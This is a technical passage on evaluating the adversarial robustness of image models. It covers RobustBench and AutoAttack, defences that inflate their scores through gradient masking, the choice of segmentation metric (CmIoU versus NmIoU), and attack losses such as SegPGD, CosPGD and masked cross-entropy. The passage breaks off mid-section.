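AutoAttack scores are comparable only if the images, the radius and the settings are the same. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that fixes all three. The leaderboard's maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on submitted models instead of copying the developers' reported scores. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, so AutoAttack is still the default test six years after its release.

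### From checklists to a leaderboard

Before AutoAttack, the main protection against a poor evaluation was a checklist. Athalye and colleagues published signs of masked gradients in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues published guidelines a year later. Both leave the hardest part, designing an adaptive attack, to the inventors of the defence. Croce and colleagues recount that in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues examined recent defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks, and still broke many of these defences with new adaptive attacks.

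The maintainers of RobustBench call adaptive attacks "great" but very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. They noticed that broken defences kept stopping standard attacks in the same few ways, so they exclude defences that work in those ways and run one fixed test on the rest.

Before RobustBench, RobustML collected claims about defences and outside attempts to break them, but it ran no attacks of its own, and the outside attempts were too rare. DEEPSEC ran many attacks but reported the average over them, which hides failures. For example, a model with 90% accuracy under three weak attacks and 0% under a strong one averages 67.5%, although its robust accuracy is 0%. Two competitions, in 2017 and 2018, had closing dates, so they captured only the best defences of the time. RobustBench has no closing date, reports the worst case over its attacks, and also accepts results from outside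 attackers.

### Which models RobustBench accepts

RobustBench uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On the two CIFAR collections, the ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 and the ℓ2 radius is 0.5. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ radius is 4/255. (A separate leaderboard covers noise, blur and other corruptions that involve no attacker.)

The two CIFAR limits allow changes of different sizes. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 colour values. If all of them move by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.7, which is more than three times the ℓ2 limit. An ℓ2 attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by only 2.3 of the 255 steps, but the attacker can instead change a few pixels by much more.

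A model must also meet three conditions:

1. Its gradients with respect to the image are not generally zero. A defence that rounds colour values to a few levels fails this condition, because a tiny change to the image then usually changes nothing in the output, which leaves only the weaker attacks without gradients.
2. It gives the same output every time it sees the same image. If the label varies from run to run, robust accuracy itself needs another definition, and averaging the gradients over several runs doesn't always produce a strong attack.
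3. It doesn't solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Computing a gradient through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits usually make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. The project's documentation exempts defences with a provable guarantee from this criticism, including some that rely on randomness, but RobustBench doesn't rank those either. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but they chose to rank fewer defences so that the ranking would be reliable. They promise to relax the rules if somebody finds a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds. A defence's absence from RobustBench is therefore not evidence that it is weak.

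Finally, the developers have to publish a paper describing the method and share the trained model. RobustBench may list a model temporarily without this last step, but marks the result as unverified.

### The scores in April 2026

In early April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 had 99 entries. These five from RobustBench show how far the field has come (accuracy in %):

| Model | Network | Additional training images | Unattacked | Robust |
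|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Best entry of October 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | yes | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| Best entry of 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| Leader in April 2026 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

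The numbers in a network's name are its depth and width multiplier. On CIFAR-100, the leading model had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues built the leading CIFAR-10 model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, where they worked out how robustness grows with model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. Even this model classifies 20% of all test images correctly when they are unaltered but incorrectly when they are attacked.

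Much of the progress has come from larger networks and more data. A 2022 entry reaches 58.04% with a WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra images, like the model of Mądry and colleagues. Better training methods thus account for about 14 of the 30 points between their model and the leader. A fair comparison of two methods needs entries with the same network and the same data. The column for extra data doesn't count synthetic images, so the leader is marked as using no extra data even though it was trained on 300 million of them.

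The leaderboard may also be out of date. None of its CIFAR-10 entries has a venue or date later than 2024, and as of August 2025 the project's code had last changed on 31 March of that year, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. A defence published since then could be better than the leader but missing from the table.

Another problem is that RobustBench lists almost no ordinary models, which makes it hard to see how much clean accuracy the robust ones give up. *VanillaBench* raises this problem, though it says RobustBench lists only robust models. The CIFAR-10 table has one ordinary model, with 94.78% clean accuracy, and the CIFAR-100 table has none. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 is about one point below that ordinary model, but about six points below the best clean accuracy, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at about 100%.

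### How often a better attack turns up

Each row lists the AutoAttack robust accuracy and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack reported to RobustBench has reached. Both are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, so the lower one is closer to it and determines the ranking.

The two scores are the same on 83 of the 99 CIFAR-10 rows. On 11 rows they differ by 0.01 to 0.13 points, which is between 1 and 13 of the 10,000 test images. On the other five they differ by 0.37, 2.18, 3.14, 7.08 and 11.10 points. For CIFAR-100, the scores are the same on 34 of 38 rows, differ by at most 0.11 points on three, and differ by 2.53 points on one.

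Two equal scores are weak evidence, because they can mean that nobody has submitted a better attack. The 11 rows with tiny gaps are more informative. They come from three papers that ran a second strong attack, MultiTargeted, in addition to AutoAttack, and it found almost nothing that AutoAttack had missed. Croce and colleagues report similarly small gaps for the model of Mądry and colleagues, which is often used to test new attacks. The best attack on it was 0.03 points ahead of the second best, which was 0.04 points ahead of the third.

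AutoAttack has therefore held up well on ordinary adversarially trained networks. The five larger gaps are all for models with an unusual component. The smallest of these gaps, 0.37 points, is for a mixture of two networks, and the mixture's inventors reported the lower score themselves.

### Gains that disappeared

MeanSparse, a defence from June 2024, shows how a model can score higher under AutoAttack without becoming more robust. It is an operator added to a network after adversarial training. It replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, so that small changes to the image don't spread further through the network. But a feature that no longer reacts to small changes also has no gradient, so the operator hides part of the information that APGD needs.

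The adaptive attack on MeanSparse is APGD, with both of its losses, plus the remedy that Athalye and colleagues introduced for cleaning steps, known as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For the gradient, a smooth function takes the operator's place. RobustBench lists three MeanSparse models, and it also lists the models from which they were made. The last row of the table shows another defence with the same pattern (robust accuracy in %):

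| Addition | Underlying model | Underlying model alone | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse | RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse | WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Stable Neural ODE | WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

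Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add between 1.0 and 2.1 points. Under the adaptive attack, all three models scored lower than the same networks without MeanSparse. This removes the evidence that MeanSparse helps, but it doesn't prove that MeanSparse does harm, since a better attack might lower the scores of the underlying models too. If RobustBench ranked models by AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would be first on both CIFAR leaderboards.

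Stable Neural ODE adds a block that solves a differential equation, meant to pull a disturbed input back to a stable point. In an even simpler attack, the attacker ran APGD on the underlying model without the block, then tested the defended model on the resulting images. Together with AutoAttack, these images lowered robust accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%, which moved the model from what would have been fifth place to sixteenth.

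The largest gap is for the k-winners-take-all network. AutoAttack had reduced its claimed 52.4% to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues then reduced it to 7.4% by running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. AutoAttack exposed most of the exaggeration, but its figure was still more than twice the best known one.

After this case, Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack show a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. RobustBench marks the k-winners-take-all and Stable Neural ODE entries as potentially unreliable for this reason, but not the MeanSparse ones. The warning is bound to miss mild masking on a model that is otherwise robust. On the model of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack alone left about nine points more robust accuracy than the gradient attacks did. If a defence weakened the gradient attacks by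 three points there, Square Attack would still be weaker than they are, and the warning might well not appear.

The transfer attack on Stable Neural ODE suggests an easy additional check for any defence built on an existing robust model, which is to attack the original model and test the defended one on the resulting images. If some of these images fool the defended model where AutoAttack had failed, its AutoAttack score was too high. MeanSparse shows why computing the gradient with the new component replaced by something smooth is also useful. Both checks can use existing attack algorithms and only require looking at what the defence adds.

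### Overfitting to a fixed test

A known, fixed test can also mislead researchers who aren't trying to game it. If someone tries twenty versions of a defence and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score, that version may be the most robust, or it may be the one on which AutoAttack happens to work worst. Croce and colleagues recognise this danger, so they ask for adaptive attacks from outside researchers.

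The leaderboard shows little sign of overfitting among ordinary adversarially trained models, at least where someone has run a second attack. MeanSparse and Stable Neural ODE look more like cases of overfitting, though we can't tell from their scores how their inventors arrived at the designs. The remedy's weakness is that it depends on volunteers, as RobustML did. When nobody volunteers, RobustBench is better off than RobustML because it still has the AutoAttack score, but its "best known" column then only repeats that score.

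Researchers used to test new attacks on two well-known defences, one of them by Mądry and colleagues, and Croce and colleagues suspect that some attacks overfitted to those two. RobustBench therefore also offers its models for download (more than 80 when the paper appeared), so that researchers can test attacks on a wider range.

### Ensembles built by an algorithm

Croce and Hein chose the four attacks in AutoAttack by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, let an algorithm called AutoAE make the choice. It starts with an empty ensemble A and a pool of candidate attacks, which includes those used in AutoAttack. If Q(A) is the share of images that at least one attack in A turns into adversarial examples, AutoAE adds the attack a and number of steps t with the largest gain per step:

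$$(a^*, t^*) = \arg\max_{(a,t)} \frac{Q(A \oplus (a,t)) - Q(A)}{t},$$

where ⊕ means adding to the ensemble. Suppose the ensemble already breaks 40% of the images. One candidate would raise this to 46% in 50 steps, a gain of 0.12 points per step, and another would raise it to 48% in 100 steps, a gain of 0.08. AutoAE adds the first and then compares all candidates again. It stops when no candidate breaks any more images or when the next one would exceed the total step limit.

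Liu and colleagues prove that, with this rule, AutoAE reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same candidates and the same number of steps. The proof relies on the fact that an attack never adds more to a large ensemble than it would have added to a smaller part of it, because the larger ensemble may already break some of the same images. The guarantee covers only the model and images on which AutoAE builds the ensemble, so its performance on other models has to be tested.

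Liu and colleagues built one ensemble of attacks for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and ran them unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench defences across all three image collections. The ensembles matched or beat both AutoAttack and a competing method, in which each attack starts from the previous one's result, on all but one defence. On 29 defences, they lowered the score below the lowest known at the time.

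These 29 results suggest that many of the equal scores on RobustBench would no longer be equal under a slightly better attack. The April 2026 CIFAR tables list no scores from AutoAE, so "best known" means the best that has reached the leaderboard.

AutoAE is a good choice for somebody who wants the lowest score on an adversarially trained model. It is less clear whether it would help where AutoAttack went badly wrong. The top models on RobustBench mostly use variants of adversarial training, much like the models on which Liu and colleagues built their ensembles, so success there is little evidence that AutoAE can handle masked gradients. AutoAE also only chooses among existing attacks, whereas the attack on MeanSparse worked because somebody changed how the gradient was computed.

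Croce and colleagues promised to replace AutoAttack if a new attack that needed no tuning consistently beat it on many models with a similar amount of computation. AutoAE arguably meets this condition, but the leaderboard still uses AutoAttack. Keeping it makes practical sense, because scores under a new standard couldn't be compared with the old ones until somebody had retested every model.

### What the score has to do with practice

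Even a perfect attack would measure robustness only to the changes RobustBench allows, so, as Croce and colleagues acknowledge, a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. They took the radii, which limit the size of those changes, from earlier work that chose them to keep the correct label the same, not from a study of what attackers do.

Another limitation is that most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels. When the RobustBench paper appeared, the ℓ∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10 had 63 entries and the one for ImageNet had six. An ImageNet picture at 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many colour values for an attacker to change, which is one reason not to expect a CIFAR-10 score to carry over to larger images. Resolution also varies among the ImageNet models themselves.

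Croce and colleagues defend the benchmark by pointing out that robust accuracy is related to other useful properties. Among their CIFAR-10 models, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to have higher ordinary accuracy on pictures from other sources and on pictures with natural corruptions. This correlation doesn't show that adversarial robustness caused the improvement, because robust accuracy often rises with clean accuracy anyway.

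*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) examines attackers who use a face-recognition model to reconstruct the faces in its training data. Surprisingly, defences that made reconstruction harder also made the models more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and a linear fit on robust accuracy predicted reconstruction success almost perfectly (R² = 0.95). Robust accuracy thus measures something that matters on larger, realistic images, but a high score does not show that a model is secure in general, since the more robust models here were easier to exploit.

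The score is also an average over all classes, and Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely between the ten CIFAR-10 classes. ℓ∞ attacks hurt recognition of deer especially badly. Models with higher overall robust accuracy usually had smaller relative differences between classes, but some training methods widened these differences, so two models with nearly the same score can fail on different images.

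## Choosing the metric for a segmentation test

An attack on a segmentation model can succeed on some pixels and fail on others, so a test can't just count the images the model still gets right, as RobustBench does for classifiers. The tester has to choose how to average the errors over pixels, classes and images, and the same model can look fairly robust under one average and fragile under another.

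One way to restore a yes-or-no result is to count an image as broken once 99% of its pixels have the wrong label. Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation that reaches such a target. Halmosi and colleagues ran several of them and found that ordinary models withstood only perturbations below a quarter of one colour step. Models trained on batches that were half adversarial withstood less than half a step, which is still finer than an ordinary image file can store. The threshold works well for showing that a model has no robustness, but it misses partial damage. If objects cover a quarter of a photograph, an attack that erases all of them from the prediction changes the labels of only 25% of the pixels, so the image still counts as unbroken.

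### Pooled and image-wise mIoU

Most papers report pixel accuracy and mIoU instead. With more than one test image, there are two ways to compute mIoU. The usual way adds up the pixel counts of each class over the whole test set, computes one IoU per class, and averages over the classes. Halmosi and colleagues call this CmIoU:

$$\text{CmIoU} = \frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} TP_{cn}}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}\big)},$$

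where C is the number of classes, N is the number of images, and $TP_{cn}$, $FP_{cn}$ and $FN_{cn}$ are the true positives, false positives and false negatives of class c in image n. The other way computes the IoU of each class in each image first and averages afterwards, which gives NmIoU:

$$\text{NmIoU} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}}.$$

Suppose a test set has two photographs of 200,000 pixels each. The first shows a bird that covers 9,000 pixels, the second shows a distant bird that covers 100, and everything else is background. The attack doesn't change the model's predictions on the first photograph, but it makes the model label the whole bird in the second as background.

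| | Bird | Background | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled IoU (CmIoU) | 9,000/9,100 = 98.9% | 99.97% | 99.4% |
| IoU averaged by image (NmIoU) | (100% + 0%)/2 = 50% | 99.97% | 75.0% |

Pixel accuracy is 99.98%, although the model no longer detects the smaller of the two birds. If the attack had erased the large bird instead, the pooled IoU of the bird class would have been 1.1%, and the image-wise IoU would again have been 50%. CmIoU thus weights each bird by its size, while NmIoU weights each photograph equally.

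Which is better depends on what the model is for. Someone who measures the area of forest in satellite pictures wants every pixel to count the same, and pooling does that within each class. For a car, the distant pedestrian matters as much as the near one, so NmIoU is closer to what its designers need to know. (Even NmIoU doesn't count objects. If both birds were in the same photograph, it would pool them too.)

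NmIoU also suits the way attacks work. An attacker alters one image at a time, and NmIoU scores each image separately, so the worst result for each image gives the worst average. CmIoU is calculated from all the test images together. In their segmentation paper, Croce and colleagues consider it intractable to attack directly, so they attack a substitute, but they still report CmIoU, as most researchers do.

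### Classes that an image doesn't contain

The formula for NmIoU is undefined when a class appears in neither the photograph nor the model's prediction. For example, if a photograph contains no cow and the model predicts none, the IoU of the cow class is 0/0. Most of these tests use PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class for everything else, and a typical photograph shows only a few of these classes. Pooling avoids the problem because every class occurs somewhere in the test set.

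Neither the paper by Halmosi and colleagues nor its supplement gives a rule for this case, but their results exclude two possibilities:

- If an absent class counted as 0, a photograph with three classes could score at most 3/21, or 14%. They report averages above 70% on unattacked images.
- If it counted as 1, even a completely wrong prediction would usually score well, because most classes would be absent from both the photograph and the prediction. They report 0.00% for ordinary models under attack.

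So they must leave absent classes out of the average, at least where those scores come from. A program can do this by skipping every class missing from the true label map, or by skipping only classes missing from both the true map and the predicted one. For example, a prediction for a photograph of a bird might be perfect except for one pixel labelled cow. Under the first rule, the image scores almost exactly 100%. Under the second, the cow class enters the average with an IoU of 0/(0+1+0) = 0, and the score drops to 67%. If there were stray pixels from seven classes, the second rule would give a score of 22%, although more than 99.99% of the pixels are right.

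The second rule follows the formula more closely, since the fraction is undefined only when the class is missing from both maps, but it makes NmIoU very sensitive to errors that few people would call serious. A published NmIoU needs the rule stated next to it. For measuring lost objects, it is better to use the first rule or ignore predicted regions of a few pixels.

### The size bias on PASCAL VOC

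The most striking results for NmIoU concern the PIR-AT models, the segmentation models that Croce, Singh and Hein adversarially trained from a robust ImageNet classifier. Halmosi and colleagues tested two of them, built on the "tiny" and "small" versions of a network called ConvNeXt, with ten attacks at a radius of 8/255. For each image they kept the result of the most damaging attack. The table also has a row for the weakest single attack in the set (all values in %):

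| Model | Condition | Pixel accuracy | CmIoU | NmIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Unattacked | 92.75 | 72.09 | 74.07 |
| Tiny | Weakest single attack | 92.37 | 69.07 | 20.02 |
| Tiny | Worst of ten attacks | 71.84 | 32.79 | 13.20 |
| Small | Unattacked | 93.10 | 73.53 | 75.11 |
| Small | Weakest single attack | 92.70 | 70.42 | 20.21 |
| Small | Worst of ten attacks | 70.57 | 32.66 | 12.89 |

Under the full set of attacks, the tiny model keeps 45% of its CmIoU but only 18% of its NmIoU. Halmosi and colleagues interpret this as a size bias, where the models protect large objects and "sacrifice the small ones".

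Halmosi and colleagues support this reading by comparing the models with a PSPNet network they trained only on adversarial images. Under attack, that network has almost the same NmIoU, 13.31%, and a similar distribution of scores over individual images, but its CmIoU is only 5.88%. If two models do equally badly on the average image and one does much better on pooled pixels, that one probably segments the large objects correctly. They also show two photographs of birds in which the attack deletes the small birds completely, while the tiny PIR-AT model preserves much of the large one.

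The explanation is plausible, but the results for the weakest attack cast doubt on how much of the gap it accounts for. That attack lowers the tiny model's accuracy by 0.4 points, its CmIoU by 3 points and its NmIoU by 54 points. Almost nine tenths of the fall in NmIoU therefore happens under an attack that hardly changes the predictions. The model also still labels 84% of the object pixels correctly, compared with 86% before the attack.

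Erasing objects can't alone produce such a fall. In a photograph of one bird against a background, a model that misses the whole bird but keeps a background IoU of 90% still has a mean IoU of 45%. For erasure alone to lower the score to 20%, the typical photograph would need to contain four or five classes, and the model would have to miss every object in it.

Stray pixels could explain the low NmIoU under the second rule for absent classes. Suppose a photograph has an IoU of 95% for the background and 80% for the bird, so its score is 87.5%. Stray pixels from seven other classes would lower the score to 19%. Seven is a lot for such a weak attack, though, and another result makes it doubtful that stray pixels are the whole explanation. One attack left a PSPNet model from an earlier study with 72.60% accuracy, far below the tiny PIR-AT model's 92.37%, but with 41.61% NmIoU, twice as high as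 the tiny model's. A model with so many more wrong pixels should have had more stray classes as well. The attacked images may also have been scored differently for the PIR-AT models. Rerunning the public code with the rule for absent classes written out could settle this.

The fall from 74% to 13% is thus poor evidence for a size bias, and it probably reflects the metric more than the attack. The bird photographs are better evidence, but there are only two of them. A direct test would group the objects by size and measure the share of each group's pixels that keep the correct label under attack. Stray pixels elsewhere in the image wouldn't affect the result.

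The PIR-AT models still aren't robust in a strong sense. Their CmIoU falls from 72% to 33%, a large drop that doesn't depend on how absent classes are treated. The choice between the two averages matters less on some datasets. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the fully adversarially trained PSPNet scores 20.29% CmIoU and 22.67% NmIoU under attack.

### Background pixels

In the validation set of PASCAL VOC, 74% of the pixels are background. A program that ignores the photograph and labels every pixel as background has 74% pixel accuracy, and no attack can lower it. The tiny PIR-AT model's pixel accuracy under attack is 71.84%, slightly lower than that program's.

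The program that labels every pixel as background gets a CmIoU of only 3.5%, the average of 74% for the background and 0% for each of the 20 other classes. Its NmIoU can be much higher. In a photograph where a single object covers 26% of the pixels, it scores (74% + 0%)/2 = 37%, nearly three times the tiny PIR-AT model's score under attack. Anyone who reports robust accuracy or NmIoU on data like this should also report the score of this constant prediction.

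One possible remedy is to leave out the background, as many researchers do in training, scoring or both. Croce and colleagues consider this unrealistic because an attacker has no reason to spare the background, so a model has to be robust on every pixel, whatever its true label. They train their models with background as an additional class and report that this has little effect on ordinary performance.

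Halmosi and colleagues scored the models both ways. These are the results for the tiny PIR-AT model (in %):

| Metric | All pixels, unattacked | All pixels, attacked | Object pixels only, unattacked | Object pixels only, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.75 | 71.84 | 86.39 | 52.99 |
| CmIoU | 72.09 | 32.79 | 79.68 | 43.14 |
| NmIoU | 74.07 | 13.20 | 42.29 | 7.31 |

Pixel accuracy shows most clearly that objects are more vulnerable than the background. The model keeps 77% of its accuracy over all pixels but only 61% over object pixels. The difference is very large for the PSPNet model trained entirely on adversarial images, which under attack has 46.15% accuracy over all pixels and 9.06% over object pixels. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that such models essentially learn to predict and protect the background.

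CmIoU goes up without the background because false positives there are no longer counted. Suppose an attack leaves a 100-pixel bird intact but makes the model label another 100 pixels of empty sky as bird. The IoU of the bird class is 100/200, or 50%. If the test ignores every pixel whose true label is background, the false bird pixels are left out and the IoU is 100%. False positives matter in practice, for example when a car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, which supports Croce and colleagues' position that the background should be included.

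Excluding the background cuts NmIoU by almost half, even on unattacked images, where it falls from 74.07% to 42.29%. Under attack, the model keeps about 18% of its NmIoU with the background and 17% without it, so the lower score doesn't mean that the objects are more vulnerable. A likely cause is again the handling of classes. If the model labels a few pixels of a bird as background, the background class may still enter the average with an IoU of zero. A bird with an IoU of 85% would then give the photograph a score of 42.5%, close to the reported average. This is a guess, because Halmosi and colleagues write that they don't count the background's IoU in these results, but NmIoU also falls by almost half for ordinary models.

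The best practice is to attack and score all pixels, and to report accuracy over object pixels as a second figure. Cityscapes is an exception because its "void" label marks pixels outside the scored classes, and Halmosi and colleagues excluded these. On every dataset, they also excluded background pixels from the minimal-perturbation attacks, so on PASCAL VOC these attacks didn't target three quarters of the image. This partly explains the attacks' weak results on that dataset.

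### Resizing, cropping and tiling

Two papers' results may be computed with the same metric but on different versions of the images. PASCAL VOC images vary in size, so researchers resize them before the test, and they do so in different ways.

According to Halmosi and colleagues, Croce and colleagues scale every photograph to 512 × 512 pixels and attack only the central 473 × 473. The crop discards the outer 15% of the pixels, and the scaling distorts any photograph that isn't square. Halmosi and colleagues keep the proportions and attack the full image. They report scaling the longer side to 512 pixels in their main text, but the shorter side in their supplement. A photograph of 500 × 375 pixels becomes 512 × 384 if the longer side is scaled and 683 × 512 if the shorter side is, which leaves 78% more pixels for the attacker to change and for the model to classify correctly.

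The studies behind DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT, two earlier methods of adversarial training for segmentation, cut each image into overlapping tiles and attacked the tiles. They averaged the predictions where tiles overlap, which improves the result in the same way as averaging several models. If the attacks on neighbouring tiles run separately, a pixel in the overlap also gets two different perturbations. The predictions then don't come from a single altered image, so the score is no longer an upper bound on robustness to one.

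These studies gave the unattacked images a further advantage by averaging the model's predictions for each image and its mirror image. Halmosi and colleagues report that this improves the clean scores considerably. The studies did not use averaging on the attacked images, so the published clean scores come from a better system than the one under attack.

Some of these steps appear only in the code. Halmosi and colleagues reproduced the published values after finding the steps there and copying them.

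The effect is visible in what appears to be the same tiny PIR-AT model. On unattacked images, Croce and colleagues report a pooled mIoU of 75.9% and Halmosi and colleagues report 72.1%. Under attack, the figures are 34.6% and 32.8%. This 1.8-point gap is less than half the gap on unattacked images, so the difference in preparation could account for all of it, even though Halmosi and colleagues used more attacks. The pixel accuracies under attack, 71.7% and 71.8%, also show no gain from the additional attacks. Measuring what an additional attack contributes requires running it on the same prepared images as the others.

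## Choosing the attack loss for segmentation

The loss that an attack maximizes can greatly change the measured robustness. Matyasko and colleagues attacked the tiny PIR-AT model on PASCAL VOC at a radius of 12/255 with six losses and otherwise identical settings. Pixel accuracy was 53.1% under the cross-entropy attack and 30.7% under the most effective of the six.

Cross-entropy can be a poor loss for attacking classifiers because its gradient can vanish. In segmentation, the gradient is often strong, but most of it comes from pixels the model already gets wrong.

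### Which pixels drive the gradient

Write $z_{ak}$ for the logit of class k at pixel a, and $L_a$ for the loss of that pixel. The gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x \sum_a L_a = \sum_a\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L_a}{\partial z_{ak}}\,\nabla_x z_{ak}.$$

The last factor depends on the network, and the factor before it depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, the loss factor is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. With only two classes, both have the size $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is again the probability of the correct class. A pixel that the model labels correctly with $p_y = 0.9$ has an influence of 0.1, and a wrong pixel with $p_y = 0.01$ has an influence of 0.99. The wrong pixel has about ten times as much influence on how the attack changes the image, although lowering its $p_y$ further does not reduce pixel accuracy.

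With more classes, the influence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Croce and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_z L\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y),$$

and both bounds rise as $p_y$ falls. For the 21 classes of PASCAL VOC, they put the wrong pixel's influence at between 3 and 14 times the correct one's.

This gets worse as the attack succeeds. Suppose that 10% of the pixels are wrong with $p_y = 0.01$ and 90% are correct with $p_y = 0.9$. In the two-class case, the wrong pixels have a combined influence of 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 and the correct ones 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. More than half of the total influence therefore already comes from pixels that the attack no longer needs to change. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, tracked the two groups during a PGD attack on an adversarially trained PSPNet and found that the wrong pixels' loss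 dominated the total. PGD can still flip the remaining pixels, but it needs many more iterations.

### SegPGD

Gu and colleagues split the loss into a part for the correct pixels and a part for the wrong ones, and change the weights during the run:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{a\ \text{correct}} L_a + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{a\ \text{wrong}} L_a, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

Here N is the number of pixels, t is the current iteration and T is the total number of iterations. In a run of 100 iterations, λ is 0 at the first, 0.25 at the 51st and 0.495 at the last. So the attack starts by using only the correctly classified pixels and ends by weighting all pixels almost equally, which amounts to ordinary PGD.

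Gu and colleagues report that keeping λ at 0 throughout doesn't work well, because wrong pixels can become correct again once the attack ignores them. A fixed λ between 0 and 0.5 didn't always help either, for a similar reason. The shape of the schedule seems to matter little, since logarithmic and exponential versions worked about as well as the linear one.

SegPGD's weights lose their effect early, though. For the two pixels above, at 0.9 and 0.01, the cross-entropy gradient of the wrong pixel is ten times that of the correct one. The wrong pixel therefore has the larger influence again once λ passes about 0.09, which happens at iteration 20 of 100.

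### CosPGD

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object that SegPGD looks only at whether a pixel is right or wrong and ignores how confident the model is. A pixel's weight also jumps when its label changes. They multiply each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine of the angle between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere:

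$$w_a = \frac{p_y}{\|p\|_2}.$$

In the two-class example, the weight is 0.994 for the correctly classified pixel and 0.010 for the misclassified one. The weight changes smoothly between these values, so CosPGD needs no schedule.

Agnihotri and colleagues compared gradients between successive iterations on PASCAL VOC and found that their direction changed less often under CosPGD than under PGD or SegPGD. After 100 iterations at a radius of about 8/255, an ordinary DeepLabV3 network had an mIoU of 6.79% under PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost 0% under CosPGD. In one of their examples, PGD and SegPGD made the network label most of the image as a class that was present in part of it, so that part was still labelled correctly. CosPGD made the network label that part as a different class.

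Implementations of CosPGD should hold the weight fixed while taking the gradient. The published formula puts the weight inside the gradient, which, taken literally, would work against the attack. For small $p_y$, the product of weight and loss behaves like $-p_y\log p_y$, which goes to zero with $p_y$. Gradient ascent on this product would therefore push a pixel with $p_y = 0.01$ back towards the correct class.

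### Masked cross-entropy

The most direct remedy is to drop the wrong pixels altogether, which is what λ = 0 does in SegPGD. Croce and colleagues nevertheless adopted this masked cross-entropy,

$$L_{\text{MCE}} = \mathbb 1\big[\arg\max_k z_k = y\big]\cdot(-\log p_y),$$

and made it one of the three losses in their ensemble, SEA.

They acknowledge the risk that Gu and colleagues described. Suppose a step lowers a pixel's $p_y$ from 0.51 to 0.49 in a two-class task. The pixel is now misclassified and no longer counts in the loss, so the next step can raise $p_y$ back to 0.51. An attack can oscillate like this on many pixels at once.

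The mask causes a second problem for Auto-PGD, which sets its step size by checking whether the loss has risen. When the correct class has probability 0.51, the pixel contributes 0.67 to the loss. At 0.49 the pixel is misclassified and the mask removes its contribution, so the loss falls even though the attack has succeeded on that pixel. Croce and colleagues avoid this by applying the mask only to the gradient and measuring progress with the unmasked loss.

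Oscillation seems to do more harm when the radius is small. Croce and colleagues conjecture that a large radius lets the attack push misclassified pixels far past the decision boundary, so they are unlikely to return. With a small radius, many of these pixels stay close to the boundary, and the attack has to keep holding them on the wrong side. The results of Matyasko and colleagues on the tiny PIR-AT model fit this explanation. At 12/255, masking the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy from 53.1% to 31.5%, but at 4/255 accuracy was 89.2% with masking and 89.0% without it. On both robust models they tested on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes besides the background, masking lowered accuracy by about 10 points at 12/255 but by at most 0.5 points at 4/255.

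### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Croce and colleagues also wanted a loss that turns its attention away from wrong pixels without a mask. They chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It compares each with their average m:

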